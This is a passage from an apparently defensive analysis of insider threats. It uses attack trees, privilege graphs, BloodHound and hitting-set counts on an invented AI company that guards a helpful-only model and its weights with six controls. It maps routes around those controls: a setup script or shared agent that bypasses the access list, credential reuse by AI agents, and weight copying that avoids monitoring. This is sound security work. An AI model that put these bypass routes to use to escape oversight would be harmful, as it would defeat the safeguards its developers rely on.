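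The model is written in Little-JIL, a language for describing processes. It specifies the order of the steps and, for each step, the records that go in and come out, the type of person or machine that does the work, and what happens when something goes wrong. In Yolo County, officials compare the number of ballots from each precinct with its cover sheet, scan the ballots, check that the tallies match and add them to the total. If the tallies don't match, they scan the ballots again or count them by hand. Finally, they audit 1% of the ballots manually and report the totals to the state.

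The researchers chose one hazard, that the wrong final tallies reach the reporting step. Their software generated a fault tree and found 12 minimal cut sets, of which the paper prints three:

- A recount produces a wrong result.
- A second scan produces a wrong tally, and the random audit reports no discrepancy.
- The first scan produces a wrong tally, the check that tallies match reports no discrepancy, and neither does the random audit.

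The recount is a single point of failure, since one event is enough to cause the hazard. The published model doesn't break the recount into smaller steps, so the researchers called for more detail about how someone could attack it. That detail could change the result, because the model assigns both an official and an observer to the recount, and the single event may contain a check that the tree doesn't show.

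Whether a cut set can become an insider attack depends on who performs its steps. Bishop and colleagues distinguish single-insider attacks, which one person can carry out alone, from multiple-insider attacks, which require collusion. They call the versions that corrupt one record "single-insider, single-artifact sabotage" (SISAS) and "multiple-insider, single-artifact sabotage" (MISAS). The second cut set in the list could be either. The model allowed any election official to do both the second scan and the audit, so one official could enter a false tally and then approve it. The researchers fixed this with a check that prevents the same person from doing both, so the attack would require two officials to cooperate. More generally, they recommended that a different person or machine verify any record whose corruption could change the result.

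A set can therefore need fewer people than it has events. The same applies to the invented company, where the retraining route may need fewer than three people because the security team operates both c2 and c5.

Bishop and colleagues define an insider as any person or machine with access to restricted records, regardless of intent, so a ballot scanner is an insider but a voter is not. The attack tree is the same for a careless official and a corrupt one, so it shows where a process is fragile but not whether anyone is likely to exploit it.

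The results had other limitations, most of which the researchers acknowledged. The cut set with the second scan assumes that the audit has to fail. But an audit of 1% of the ballots will probably never look at a particular precinct, so the official could falsify only the scan and take the chance that the audit misses it. The software lists two events either way. Usage monitoring that samples a small share of requests raises the same problem for c5. A second scan also happens only after the tallies fail to match, so the opportunity is rare, but the cut set doesn't show this. Finally, the software's input specified only that both steps require an election official. If the county never assigned both to the same person, the single-insider attack would be a false alarm.

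A second example concerned ballot secrecy. Researchers in Ohio had matched voters to their votes by combining two public records, a list of voters in the order they voted and a time-stamped paper trail from the voting machines. One of the records later became confidential. Bishop and colleagues added similar time stamps to the Yolo County model and found that the official who reconciles the records would receive both. They suggested specifying and controlling more carefully which step receives which record.

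This official could see both records without defeating any control. An analyst who starts from a list of controls, as in the invented company, could easily miss a route like this because it has no controls on it. A model that follows the records from step to step is more likely to reveal it.

### Brainstorming or modelling

Brainstorming an attack tree can be quick. Sonderen brainstormed with the director and a project leader of a software consultancy, and in 45 minutes, including an introduction to the method, they produced a tree for data theft. They ran out of ideas about physical attacks on their cloud servers when they realised none of them knew where the servers were. Schneier's procedure takes longer. The analyst thinks of attacks on each goal, repeats this down the tree and gives the result to someone else to extend, possibly over several months.

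Bishop and colleagues don't report how many hours their model took, but the interviews, observation and repeated reviews must have taken far longer than an afternoon of brainstorming. They recommend the approach for important, long-lived processes in organisations that are willing to keep the model up to date.

The coverage of a brainstormed tree depends heavily on who draws it. Sonderen tested this with 34 people who knew the places they had to analyse. In the first round, 12 people had 20 minutes each to draw a tree for stealing a fridge from the kitchen of a university water sports building. Half received basic instructions, and the other half received a fuller manual with standard layers and ways to split a goal. The trees drawn with the manual had about twice as many nodes on average, but quality varied widely even among people with the same instructions.

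In the second round, 22 people, most of them working on other cases, drew one tree with the basic instructions and then another with an improved manual. The second trees had 61% more nodes on average, and participants comparing the pairs preferred them in 96 of 124 votes. Practice may explain part of the gain, because everyone had already spent time on the problem before opening the manual, though Sonderen thought the order would make almost no difference. The extra nodes may also not all represent extra routes. The experiment gives some support for using a checklist and stronger support for having more than one person draw the tree.

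It may be best for individuals, rather than the whole group, to arrange the tree. Shostack describes a team that built a large set of threat trees for American elections. The team collected threats from the literature, brainstorming and their own research, then tried to sort them into a tree in a facilitated group session. This failed, and individuals did the sorting instead. He also notes that nobody knows how many nodes a branch should have, so people drawing a tree can't tell when they have finished.

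A tree derived from a model has a clearer standard of completeness. Wideł and colleagues describe a method that checks whether the sub-goals under a node cover every path to it in a model of the system. But this only shows that the tree is complete relative to the model. The software that Bishop and colleagues used covered people performing steps incorrectly and checks failing to flag a problem, but not people refusing or delaying a step. In the invented company, a chief executive could replace the engineer who reviews the serving configuration, and software would find this route only if someone had included the power to replace staff in the model.

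Automating tree generation doesn't remove the need for expertise. Wideł and colleagues compared five tree-generation methods dating from 2014 to 2018. Three had working tools or prototypes, and two were still theoretical. One tool, for the security of buildings, can list attack paths automatically, but the list is usually long and repetitive, and experts have to define the intermediate steps that make it readable.

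In principle, a model is easier to keep up to date than a hand-drawn tree. When a process changes, the analyst edits the model and runs the software again. With a hand-drawn tree, someone has to notice the change and find every branch it affects. AI companies change their controls often, as Anthropic did with its monitoring between February and August 2026. But an outdated model still produces a neat, detailed tree, which people may trust more than an old sketch.

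With six controls and four routes, the invented company can reasonably draw its whole tree by hand and model only a few processes in detail. Good candidates are how people get onto the access list and how changes to the serving configuration are approved, because c1 and c4 each need only c5 to complete a route. Wideł and colleagues describe a similar compromise. An expert draws part of the tree, and software uses a model of the system to find an optimal attack, such as the cheapest. The software then identifies which unfinished leaves belong to that attack, so the expert knows where more detail would be most useful.

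## Building the privilege graph from actual permissions

An attack tree contains only the routes that somebody thought of or that follow from a model somebody wrote. A company's computer systems record what each account is allowed to do, and an analyst who turns these records into a graph can find routes that nobody designed.

### Held and reachable permissions

Suppose the invented company has a script that sets up accounts for new staff, and that it works as follows:

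- Any researcher can edit the script, because researchers know which tools a new colleague needs.
- The script runs under an account that can add people to any group in the identity system, which saves the administrators from doing it by hand.
- The access list for the helpful-only model (c1) is one of these groups, so the safety lead can see in one place who has access.

Each arrangement is reasonable, but together they let any researcher get onto the access list without the safety lead's approval. For an ordinary researcher, this reduces the route {c1, c5} to {c5}, leaving one control instead of two. The people who drew the tree could easily have missed this because each arrangement belongs to a different team.

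None of the researcher's own permissions concerns the helpful-only model, so the analyst has to distinguish the permissions a role holds from those it can reach by using what it holds. *State of Attack Path Management* (2025), a report from SpecterOps, the security company that makes the graphing tool BloodHound, draws the same distinction between two kinds of diagram. An access graph shows who has access to what, which is what auditors usually check. An attack graph shows what someone could gain by moving from one identity to the next. SpecterOps has found organisations where every ordinary user was an administrator of every workstation, sometimes for years, and nobody noticed because the users never exercised the power.

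### What the nodes and arrows mean

*Privilege Graph* (Dacier and Deswarte, 1994) examines whether a particular user of a shared computer could ever obtain a particular right, given the rights that everyone has now and the rules for passing rights on. Earlier researchers had proved that no procedure can answer this question for every possible system. Dacier and Deswarte studied a common special case, in which one user can grant another a whole set of rights at once. Each node in their graph is a set of privileges. An arrow from node N1 to node N2 means that every user who can acquire N1 can also acquire N2, so one can answer the question by looking for a path.

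Their running example has three users, a, b and c. At the start, only c has any rights over certain files. The rules let c grant b the rights to read and write these files, but let b grant a only the right to read them. So a can end up reading c's files through b but can never write to them. An arrow in the graph should therefore lead to exactly the privileges that someone gains. If the analyst drew it from a to the whole of b's account, the graph would wrongly show that a could write to c's files.

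Dacier and Deswarte define a node's contents by a rule, such as "everything b may read among these files", rather than by listing them. If b gains access to another file, the node includes it automatically. Similarly, a node for the invented company's access list would cover a second helpful-only model if the company later put one behind the same list.

Recording who can use whose rights also saves a lot of work. Suppose n users form a chain, each able to use the next one's rights, and each starts with the right to read m different files. Working out every file that every user could read takes m × n(n − 1)/2 steps, but recording only the links takes n − 1. For 100 users with 1,000 files each, that is 4.95 million steps compared with 99.

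Dacier, Deswarte and Kaâniche gave a plainer definition in *Models and tools for quantitative assessment of operational security* (1996). An arrow from X to Y means that a user with X's privileges has some way to gain Y's as well. Some nodes are targets and others are possible attackers, including one named "insider" that has only the minimal privileges of any registered user. Intended features can create arrows, as flaws do. Unix, for example, let users give a colleague most of their privileges without revealing a password. This feature was meant to improve security, but it still created an arrow.

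Their software built the graph of a Unix system automatically. In one example, an insider could attack a certain account directly or go through five other accounts first. The researchers estimated how long each step would take and found that the threat came mainly from the six-step path, because its steps were much easier. The length of a path is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty, and the analyst has to record the obstacles at each arrow. Dacier and colleagues suggested repeating the evaluation every day, which would show when new software or a new user had opened a path. Daily evaluations might also expose someone collecting other people's privileges a few at a time.

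### Turning records into arrows

The invented company's analyst exports four kinds of record and turns each entry into an arrow:

| Record | Example entry | Arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Group memberships | A red-team researcher belongs to the access-list group | From the researcher's account to use of the helpful-only model |
| Administrative rights | The set-up script's account can change any group | From the script's account to membership of the access list |
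| Login records | A security engineer has an open session on a shared machine | From administration of that machine to the engineer's account |
| Approval rights | A security engineer can sign a release of weights | From the engineer's account to a signed release |

Login records matter because someone who administers a machine can often act as whoever is logged in to it.

If a control blocks an arrow, the analyst labels the arrow with the control's name. For example, an ordinary researcher can submit a job that retrains the model, but the job runs only if the compute team approves it, so that arrow is labelled c3. The arrow from the researcher to the set-up script has no label because no control blocks it. The analyst then searches for paths from each role to the goal and records the labels along each path. The labels from one path make up a route. If a role can reach a control through unlabelled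 arrows alone, it can already get past that control, so the analyst crosses the control out as if the role held it.

Permission records don't cover monitoring. Someone on the access list can send requests to the helpful-only model whether or not anyone is watching, so a search that stopped at access to the model would produce the route {c1}, where the tree has {c1, c5}. The company's goal is thirty days of use that nobody stops, so the analyst adds a node for it and labels the arrow leading to that node c5.

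SpecterOps' *Attack Graph Model Design Requirements and Examples* (2025) describes how people who design their own graphs often mistakenly propose nodes and arrows that only form isolated pairs. An arrow straight from "identity administrator" to "helpful-only model" would be such a mistake, because it records a conclusion the analyst has already reached. If the identity system, the group and the model are separate nodes, the search can join them to arrows from other teams' records, which is how it would find the set-up script.

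### Powers over the controls themselves

A permissions export may list who can pass a control but omit who can change it, including who can reset accounts. If a help-desk worker can set a new password for the safety lead, the graph needs an arrow from the help desk to the safety lead's account, and from there to everything the safety lead can approve.

Another is the power to edit the rule that enforces a control. BloodHound checks for this on GitHub, a service where companies store and review code. SpecterOps' *GH_CanWriteBranch* documents an arrow that shows who can change a particular branch (a separate line of work on the code). BloodHound computes this arrow from the review requirement and any restriction on who may upload, and records why the person gets through. SpecterOps' *GH_CanEditProtection* describes a separate arrow that shows who can alter or remove the rules that protect the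 branch. Such a person can weaken the rules and then upload whatever they like. If the invented company keeps its serving configuration in such a branch, anyone who can edit the rules can bypass the review (c4).

Software may also grant powers that no administrator intended. In July 2024, Microsoft disclosed that some of VMware's server software gave full administrative rights to any directory group with a particular name, whether or not anyone had created the group for that purpose. An audit of the group's members might have found only a few administrators, but SpecterOps found that in several real networks, much larger groups of users could reach the group indirectly. VMware fixed the flaw in a later version.

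The power to appoint people is harder to represent. The chief executive can replace the safety lead, but this doesn't put the chief executive on the access list, because the new safety lead still has to agree. The arrow should therefore keep the label c1 unless the chief executive could take over the post personally. Analysts may disagree about how often a new appointee would refuse, so it is best to run the search twice, once assuming the appointee could refuse and once assuming they would agree, and report both results. The identity administrator doesn't require this judgement, because that role can edit the access list alone, which leaves only the monitoring on the route {c1, c5}.

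### A bank branch with its people in the graph

Ortalo and Deswarte's *Quantitative Evaluation of Information System Security Experimented in a Bank Organization* extended the privilege graph from computers to an organisation. In work first published in 1998, they modelled a rural French bank branch with around 30 employees. They read internal documents on its jobs and procedures, spent several days there and interviewed executives. Their method also treats useful procedures as arrows. For example, when a cashier falls ill, the manager may delegate the cashier's powers to someone else, who can then get into the main safe.

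One of the branch's rules limited who could grant a loan of more than $100,000, and six of the 35 people in the model had this authority. Ortalo and Deswarte drew an arrow wherever one employee trusted another enough that the trusted person could actually obtain the first one's privileges. An export of permissions would not have shown these trust relationships. Through them, 12 of the 29 people without the authority could reach it in one step and another 14 in two. The remaining three had no path to it.

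One employee had 671 paths to the authority and another had only one, yet both were a single step away from it. Having more paths gives someone more alternatives, but it doesn't reduce the barriers on the shortest one. Ortalo and Deswarte took the results as a sign that colleagues in this line of work trust each other a great deal, not that anything was wrong. They thought regulating such trust was probably impossible and in any case undesirable.

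If a researcher abuses a security engineer's trust to obtain a signature, the researcher has defeated the second signature (c2), so an analyst counting controls should label the arrow c2. Without such labels, nearly everyone in an office where colleagues trust each other would appear to face no controls.

The two researchers also considered employees who might abuse a customer's trust to misuse anonymous bonds. They proposed that a second employee validate each transaction, so that a dishonest employee would also have to deceive a colleague. The executives judged that abusing a customer's trust was twice as hard as abusing a colleague's, which gave the original fraud an average effort of 2. If either of two colleagues could validate the transaction, the effort rose to 2.5, but with six possible validators it rose only to about 2.17, because the employee needed only one of them to be careless.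 Ortalo and Deswarte therefore recommended limiting validation to one or two people. The figures depend on the executives' guess, but the reasoning also applies to c2, where a control count would treat a second signature as one control however many people can give it.

### When an insider picks up a key

In *Towards A Theory Of Insider Threat Assessment* (2005), Chinchani, Iyer and colleagues objected that a privilege graph gives each arrow a fixed difficulty, although the difficulty depends on what the insider knows. The nodes of their "key challenge graph" are mostly computers and people. Each node can hold a key, meaning any useful information or capability, such as a password or a set of records. Each arrow has two difficulty ratings, and the lower one applies to someone who already has the right key.

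Suppose opening a database takes 10 units of effort without its key and 1 with it. If the key is on a colleague's computer that takes 3 units to get into, getting the key first reduces the total to 4. The person can then use the key from anywhere they already had access, so the attack that takes the least effort may not form a single path through the graph.

In their main example, a bank teller wants to get into the business accounts, which only the manager handles. The teller knows that the manager rarely installs security updates. The teller takes over the manager's computer, uses the manager's credentials to get a temporary key from another server, and uses that key to open the accounts. This attack needs only one technical weakness, and the bank can fix it by updating the computer. Someone who didn't know about the manager's habit might never have tried that computer.

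Chinchani and colleagues build the graph backwards from a target. They list every machine and person with access to it and note which key each arrow requires. The places that contain those keys become new targets, and the process repeats until no new targets appear. In the invented company, the analyst would start from the helpful-only model and find the access-list group, then the accounts that can change the group, then the set-up script, and finally everyone who can edit the script. This is practical for a large company because the analyst can leave out systems the search never reaches.

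Finding the lowest-cost attack is much harder than finding a shortest path. Chinchani and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They compared an exhaustive search with a faster approximate one on 1,000 random graphs of 15 nodes each. The approximate search was very accurate for attacks involving three or four nodes, but it overestimated the lowest cost by more for attacks involving 10 to 15. It could handle graphs of 200 to 300 nodes in 15 to 20 minutes. An overestimate makes an organisation look safer than it is, so an approximate result for a large graph is best treated as an upper limit on the lowest cost.

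The weights are also partly a matter of opinion, and the researchers accepted that two analysts might assign different ones. To count controls, it is enough to give each control a weight of 1, or 0 for someone who already has a way past it.

### BloodHound and AI agents

When SpecterOps released BloodHound in 2016, it covered only Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts and computers. It later added Entra ID, the cloud equivalent. *BloodHound Community Edition v8 Launches with OpenGraph* (McKernan, 2025) announced a feature that accepts data from other systems, starting with GitHub, the data platform Snowflake, the password manager 1Password and Microsoft's SQL Server databases. Users can also define their own nodes and arrows, so an AI company could add its access lists and approval system.

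In March 2026, SpecterOps' *BloodHound Enterprise Expands Beyond Microsoft* (2026) announced official extensions for GitHub, the login service Okta and Macs managed through a product called Jamf. Kohler's *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (2026) added Amazon's cloud services in July, with over 150 kinds of relationship. Kohler describes an automated build system that has no access to production, where the live service runs, but can modify a program with greater rights. That program can take on a deployment role in another account, and that role can reach production. SpecterOps sells the enterprise version, so its announcements are better evidence of what the tool covers than of how much it helps.

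The other July extension covers AI agents, which use a model to carry out tasks in other systems. Shamir (2026) explains in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* that an agent doesn't necessarily act with the rights of the person using it. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, an agent's maker can connect it to other services with their own credentials. Microsoft confirms that the agent then uses those credentials even when somebody else gives the instructions. By default, makers can either allow this or require each user to use their own credentials.

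Shamir's example is another chain of three reasonable permissions. An employee is allowed to use an agent, the agent's maker deliberately connected it to a sensitive system, and the maker needs access to that system for work. Together, these let the employee reach the system through the agent. Someone who can edit the agent has even more power, because they can change what it does while it still acts with the maker's rights.

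In the invented company, a red-team researcher could easily build an agent that queries the helpful-only model and share it with the whole research department. Every ordinary researcher could then get answers from that model without being on the access list. The graph therefore needs an arrow from everyone who can use or edit an agent to whatever the agent can do with its maker's rights.

Administrators can prevent makers from using their own credentials in this way, but Microsoft warns that scheduled and background agents will then fail because no user is present to sign in.

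Companies can also give agents their own identities. In Microsoft's system, one blueprint may have many agent identities under it, and Shamir notes that someone who takes over the blueprint may gain all of them. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) recommends finding out whether a company has any agent identities, who controls them, how they authenticate and what they can access.

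BloodHound draws the arrow from an agent to its maker's identity only when it has confirmed that the agent doesn't act with the user's credentials. It omits several other relationships, such as connections shared between people, until it can collect them reliably. Shamir argues that a graph is useful only if its arrows are accurate. This makes sense for a tool whose users have to investigate every path it reports, but a missing arrow can make a control count too high. The invented company's analyst should keep a list of suspected arrows and check whether adding them lowers any role's count.

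### When the graph and the tree disagree

A path that appears only in the graph may come from an outdated export or a misunderstood permission. The analyst should ask the owner of each system whether the arrow is real and, if possible, have someone test it under supervision. The path through the set-up script would pass this check. It means the researcher can already get past c1, but it doesn't add a fifth route to the tree, because the researcher still needs to get past both c1 and c5. The company can return the ordinary researcher's count to two by preventing the script's account from changing the access-list group. It should also stop the shared agent from using its maker's credentials.

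A route that appears only in the tree may be missing from the graph because no system records it. For example, the limit on outbound data (c6) is a network setting rather than a permission, so an export of permissions might show no path for copying the weights out. The analyst should then add the missing nodes by hand. Deleting {c2, c6} from the tree because the search didn't find it would be a serious mistake. The analyst should rule out a route only on positive evidence that one of its steps is impossible.

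Some disagreements arise because a path search follows one arrow at a time, whereas an AND in a tree can require several things at once. SpecterOps gives an example from Active Directory, where two permissions are harmless separately but together give an account control of the whole directory. BloodHound looks for accounts with both permissions and adds an arrow for them that the path search can follow. A more general solution is to make a node for every combination of controls that someone might have defeated. The invented company's six controls have 2⁶ = 64 combinations, which is manageable, but 40 controls would have more than a trillion.

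A tool that draws extra arrows for particular combinations will miss any combination its programmers didn't know about, and it will miss single arrows for the same reason. The search can find new chains of familiar steps but, like the software that generates trees, it can't find a kind of step that nobody has added. People drawing a tree may think of such a step, but they are less likely than the search to notice a long chain that runs through several teams' systems, so neither diagram should automatically overrule the other.

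After the script and the shared agent are dealt with, the invented company still has the four routes from its tree. The table of roles listed the identity administrator as holding no controls on paper, so the analyst corrects that entry by adding that the administrator can reach c1.

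## Counting controls and choosing which to strengthen

The invented company can use its list of four routes to work out the smallest number of controls each role must defeat. Its board will probably also want to know how many controls the company would have to strengthen to close every route. People often confuse these two numbers, partly because either can be called a "minimum cut".

### Exposure and repair

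Suppose a network shows an attacker's possible steps as arrows, with one control obstructing each arrow. The network's distance is the fewest controls the attacker has to defeat to reach the goal, and its minimum cut is the fewest controls the defender has to make unbeatable to block every route. If four arrows form a single chain from the start to the goal, the distance is 4, but the minimum cut is 1 because making any one control unbeatable closes the chain. If three arrows each lead straight from the start to the goal, the distance is 1, but the minimum cut is 3 because the defender has to block all three.

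The distance measures how exposed the goal is, and for a particular role it corresponds to the control count. The minimum cut measures the work needed to close every route. It can be called the repair count because it is the fewest controls that the company must make unbeatable. Confusing the two counts can make a report badly wrong, because a high control count is good but a high repair count is bad. With the three direct arrows, for example, a board might hear that an attacker faces three obstacles when there is only one.

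An intruder may need more kinds of attack than a defender has to block. In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (2002), Jha, Sheyner and Wing modelled a small computer network with two target computers and four kinds of attack. The intruder wanted full control of the computer that held a database. The researchers' software tried every combination of attacks and found that the intruder could succeed with three particular kinds but needed all three, so the defender could stop every attempt by removing any one of them.

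### Menger's theorem

The invented company's routes fit into a network with six arrows:

| From | To | Control on the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A version without refusals or filters | c1 (access list) |
| Start | A version without refusals or filters | c4 (review of serving configuration) |
| Start | Released weights | c2 (second signature) |
| Released weights | A version without refusals or filters | c3 (approval of training jobs) |
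| A version without refusals or filters | Thirty days of unrestricted use | c5 (usage monitoring) |
| Released weights | Thirty days of unrestricted use | c6 (limit on outbound data) |

Following the arrows from the start to the goal gives the same four routes as the tree. The shortest path has two arrows.

The analyst can use Menger's theorem (1927) to find the minimum cut. It states that the fewest arrows whose removal separates a start from a target equals the largest number of paths between them that share no arrow. The cut can't be smaller because the defender must remove at least one arrow from each of those paths. The harder part of the proof shows that a cut of that size always exists.

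In the company's network, the paths {c1, c5} and {c2, c6} have no arrow in common. Any third path would share an arrow with one of them, because every path ends with either c5 or c6. The minimum cut is therefore 2. The theorem also gives the company a quick way to test a proposal. If a manager claims that better monitoring alone would close every route, the analyst can disprove it by pointing to {c2, c6}, which avoids the monitoring.

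A similar rule applies to distance. If the shortest path has d arrows, the network contains d complete barriers that share no arrows, and every path must cross all of them. The company has two such barriers, one made up of the three arrows that leave the start (c1, c2 and c4) and the other of the two that enter the goal (c5 and c6). "Defence in depth" therefore has an exact meaning here, which is that an ordinary researcher who gets through one whole barrier still has another to cross.

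### Two diagrams with opposite cuts

These networks show how an attacker moves, but an engineer might instead draw what protects the goal. In that diagram, each arrow is a working control, and the goal is safe as long as an unbroken line of arrows runs from one side to the other. The attacker tries to remove enough arrows that no such line remains.

In the earlier example of the two houses, the door with two locks stays shut if either lock holds, so its protection diagram has two arrows side by side. The burglar must remove both, which makes the minimum cut 2. The house with two doors is secure only if both locks hold, so its diagram is a chain of two arrows. Removing either arrow breaks the chain, and the minimum cut is 1. In both cases, the minimum cut is the number of locks the burglar must beat.

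| What the diagram shows | Shortest path | Minimum cut |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's movement | Control count | Repair count |
| What keeps the goal protected | Repair count | Control count |

Fault-tree texts call a minimal attack set a minimal cut set because reliability engineers start with a working system and ask which failures would cut it off. A cut in their diagrams is therefore a set of failures, while a cut in a diagram of the attacker's movement is something the defender does. When an analyst reports a "minimum cut", it helps to ask which kind of diagram it came from.

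### The first table of counts

The analyst doesn't need either diagram to find a control count, because the list of minimal attack sets is enough. If M is that list and H is the set of controls that a role holds, then:

control count = the minimum, over all S in M, of |S \ H|

Here S \ H means the controls in S that are not in H, and the vertical bars mean the number of them. The table applies the formula to each role.

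| Role | Holds | {c1, c5} | {c4, c5} | {c2, c3, c5} | {c2, c6} | Control count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary researcher | None | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | **2** |
| Red-team researcher | c1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | **1** |
| Security engineer | c2, c5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| Identity administrator | None on paper | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | **2** |
| Chief executive | None on paper | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | **2** |

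These counts include only the controls each role holds on paper and assume the six controls are independent, so they are best treated as upper limits. The privilege graph shows that the identity administrator can edit the access list, which would reduce that role's count to one. The chief executive is also unlikely to face exactly the same obstacles as an ordinary researcher.

The red-team researcher and the security engineer both have a control count of one. The researcher has one route with a single control left, the monitoring, while the engineer has four such routes, each with a different control. The company could deal with the researcher's route by improving the monitoring, but no single improvement would deal with all four of the engineer's. The count doesn't show this difference because it covers only the route with the fewest controls.

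### Finding the smallest hitting sets

To close every route, the company must make at least one control on each route unbeatable. A set of controls that includes at least one from every route is called a hitting set, and the repair count is the size of the smallest hitting set.

No single control is on all four of the company's routes. Monitoring (c5) is on every route except the copying route, {c2, c6}. Adding either c2 or c6 covers that route, so {c5, c2} and {c5, c6} are both hitting sets. No other pair works, because one member must come from {c2, c6} and the other must cover both {c1, c5} and {c4, c5}, which only c5 does.

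The nuclear industry has worked on the same task for decades. US regulations require power plants to place vital equipment in specially protected "vital areas". Sandia National Laboratories' *Vital area identification for U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission nuclear power reactor licensees* (2008) describes a systematic way to find the minimum set of areas that must be protected to prevent every sabotage scenario. The method is much older. Analysts had already applied sabotage fault trees to about 30 plants, according to Varnado and Haarman's *Vital Area Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (1980). The International Atomic Energy Agency published its current guidance, *Identification and Categorization of Sabotage Targets, and Identification of Vital Areas*, in 2024.

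The analysis starts with a tree of the acts that could cause a dangerous release of radiation. Analysts link each act to the area where someone could carry it out. They then negate the tree to get a "protection tree" (Sandia course text, 2005). Each solution of the protection tree is a set of areas, and the plant would prevent sabotage by protecting all of them.

Negating a tree swaps AND and OR. The invented company's tree was:

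c5 AND (c1 OR c4 OR (c2 AND c3)), OR (c2 AND c6)

If each name now means that the control holds, the protection tree is:

(c5 OR (c1 AND c4 AND (c2 OR c3))) AND (c2 OR c6)

Multiplying this out and removing the sets that contain a smaller set leaves {c2, c5}, {c5, c6}, {c1, c2, c4} and {c1, c3, c4, c6}. The larger sets are useful because the company may be unable to make some controls reliable. Both pairs include monitoring, which is hard to perfect if it reads only a sample of requests. If the company doubts that its monitoring could be good enough, the smallest alternative is to strengthen the access list, the second signature and the review of serving configuration.

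A nuclear plant can protect any one of the candidate sets, and Sandia National Laboratories recommends choosing between them by their effects on safety, cost and operations. For the invented company, it also matters who operates the controls. The security team operates both c2 and c5, so strengthening {c2, c5} would make the company depend entirely on one team. Strengthening {c5, c6} instead would make the network team responsible for the copying route. However, c2 is also on the retraining route, where it would provide some backup if the monitoring failed.

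### When the insider operates the control

Neither pair is enough against the security engineer, who can give the second signature and silence alerts. Better monitoring software doesn't stop someone authorised to ignore it. For this role, the analyst has to cross out c2 and c5 before looking for a hitting set, which leaves the four routes {c1}, {c4}, {c3} and {c6}. The company would have to make all four controls unbeatable, so the security engineer's repair count is 4, compared with 2 for each of the other roles in the table.

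The company could instead split the security engineer's job in two:

| Role | Holds | Control count | Repair count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security engineer at present | c2, c5 | 1 | 4 |
| Monitoring engineer | c5 | 1 | 3 |
| Signing engineer | c2 | 1 | 2 |

Neither new role has a higher control count than the old one. The monitoring engineer can still reach the goal by defeating only the access list, and the signing engineer by defeating only the limit on outbound data. However, the signing engineer has only one route with a single control left on it, where the old role had four, and the company would need to fix fewer controls to stop either person. A board that looked only at control counts might miss these improvements.

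Strengthening an existing control doesn't change anyone's control count unless it makes the control unbeatable. To raise a count, the company has to add a control or take one away from the role. For example, a second monitoring system run by a different team would add a control to the three routes that use the company's machines, raising the red-team researcher's count from 1 to 2. The ordinary researcher's count would stay at 2 because {c2, c6} is unaffected. To raise it to 3, the company would need another control on the copying route.

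Phillips and Swiler considered a general version of this problem in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (1998). They wanted to place as few monitors as possible so that every likely attack path would pass at least k of them. When each monitor watches one arrow, this is known as the k-hurdle problem, and a computer can solve it efficiently. It becomes far harder in theory if one monitor covers many arrows.

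### Why shared controls make the problem hard

In the company's network, each control is on exactly one arrow, so an ordinary minimum-cut algorithm, which runs quickly even on large networks, counts the repairs correctly. In a more detailed network, usage monitoring might be on ten arrows, one for each way of sending requests to the model. The ordinary algorithm could then count ten repairs when the company has to fix only one system.

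Distances can also overcount controls, as routes did when the attack tree listed the same control twice. A chain of four arrows all labelled c5 has four steps but only one control.

The analyst should therefore count labels. *Minimum Label s-t Cut has Large Integrality Gaps* (Zhang and Tang, 2019) defines the "label cut" problem, in which every arrow has a label and the task is to find the fewest labels whose removal separates the start from the target. According to the paper, the problem arose independently in the study of attack graphs, where disabling one kind of attack removes many arrows, and in telecommunications, where two connections that look separate may use the same physical cable.

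This small change makes the problem much harder. Jha and colleagues had shown that finding the fewest attacks to remove is equivalent to finding a smallest hitting set, which is NP-complete. Even listing the combinations of attacks can be impractical. They drew a network in which an intruder can use or skip an attack at each of n stages. The drawing grows in proportion to n, but it contains 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a million for 20 stages.

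Approximate methods help only to some extent. Jha and colleagues describe a greedy algorithm that repeatedly picks the attack found in the most remaining sets. Applied to the company's controls, it would pick c5, which is on three routes, and then either c2 or c6. Either pair is the best possible answer. In general, the algorithm's result can be up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d times the size of the smallest hitting set, where d is the largest number of sets that any one item appears in. This factor is about 1.8 when d is 3 and about 14 when a control is on a million routes.

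Guarantees for methods that work directly on the network are also weak. *Approximating the Weighted Minimum Label s-t Cut Problem* (2020) presents an algorithm whose error factor grows in proportion to n^(2/3), where n is the number of nodes. For 1,000 nodes, n^(2/3) is 100. The algorithm may usually do much better than this worst case, but a company can't report a repair count of 2 if the guarantee allows an error that large.

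The problem is hard even when every route is short. *The Landscape of Minimum Label Cut (Hedge Connectivity) Problem* (2019) shows that when arrows can have several labels, guaranteeing an answer within a factor of √2 (about 1.4) of the best one is NP-hard, even if no path has more than two arrows. Zhang and Tang also cite a proof that the problem probably stays hard when the answer is a small number and the network has a very simple shape.

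It is easier to find the fewest labels whose removal splits a network into any two parts. *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Hedge Cut* (Fomin, Golovach and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for this version that stays manageable on large networks if the number of labels to remove is small. But the company needs to separate particular people from a particular goal, and this algorithm might return a cut that only isolates an unimportant printer.

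### Why a few dozen controls are manageable

These results describe the worst case for large networks, but a company may have only a few dozen controls that matter. To find a role's control count, a program can assume that the person has defeated each control in turn, then each pair, then each set of three, and stop as soon as the person can reach the goal, so it doesn't need to check every combination.

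A set of 40 controls contains 780 pairs. If an ordinary researcher can't reach the goal with no controls defeated, or by defeating any single control or pair, the count is at least 3. Checking every combination of up to five controls takes about 760,000 tests. Each test only has to find whether a path exists, which takes time roughly proportional to the size of the network, so an ordinary computer can run them all for a network of moderate size. The program handles a shared control by opening all of its arrows at once.

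The same search finds the repair count if the program closes arrows instead of opening them. It becomes slow when the answer is large, since there are almost 850 million ways to choose 10 controls from 40. Specialised software can often handle such cases. Phillips and Swiler pointed out that airlines face a closely related problem when scheduling crews, so researchers have worked hard on exact and approximate solutions.

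Even an exact algorithm can give a wrong answer if the list of arrows has errors. For a company of this size, the analyst will probably gain more accuracy by checking permissions than by improving the algorithm.

### Heat-ray

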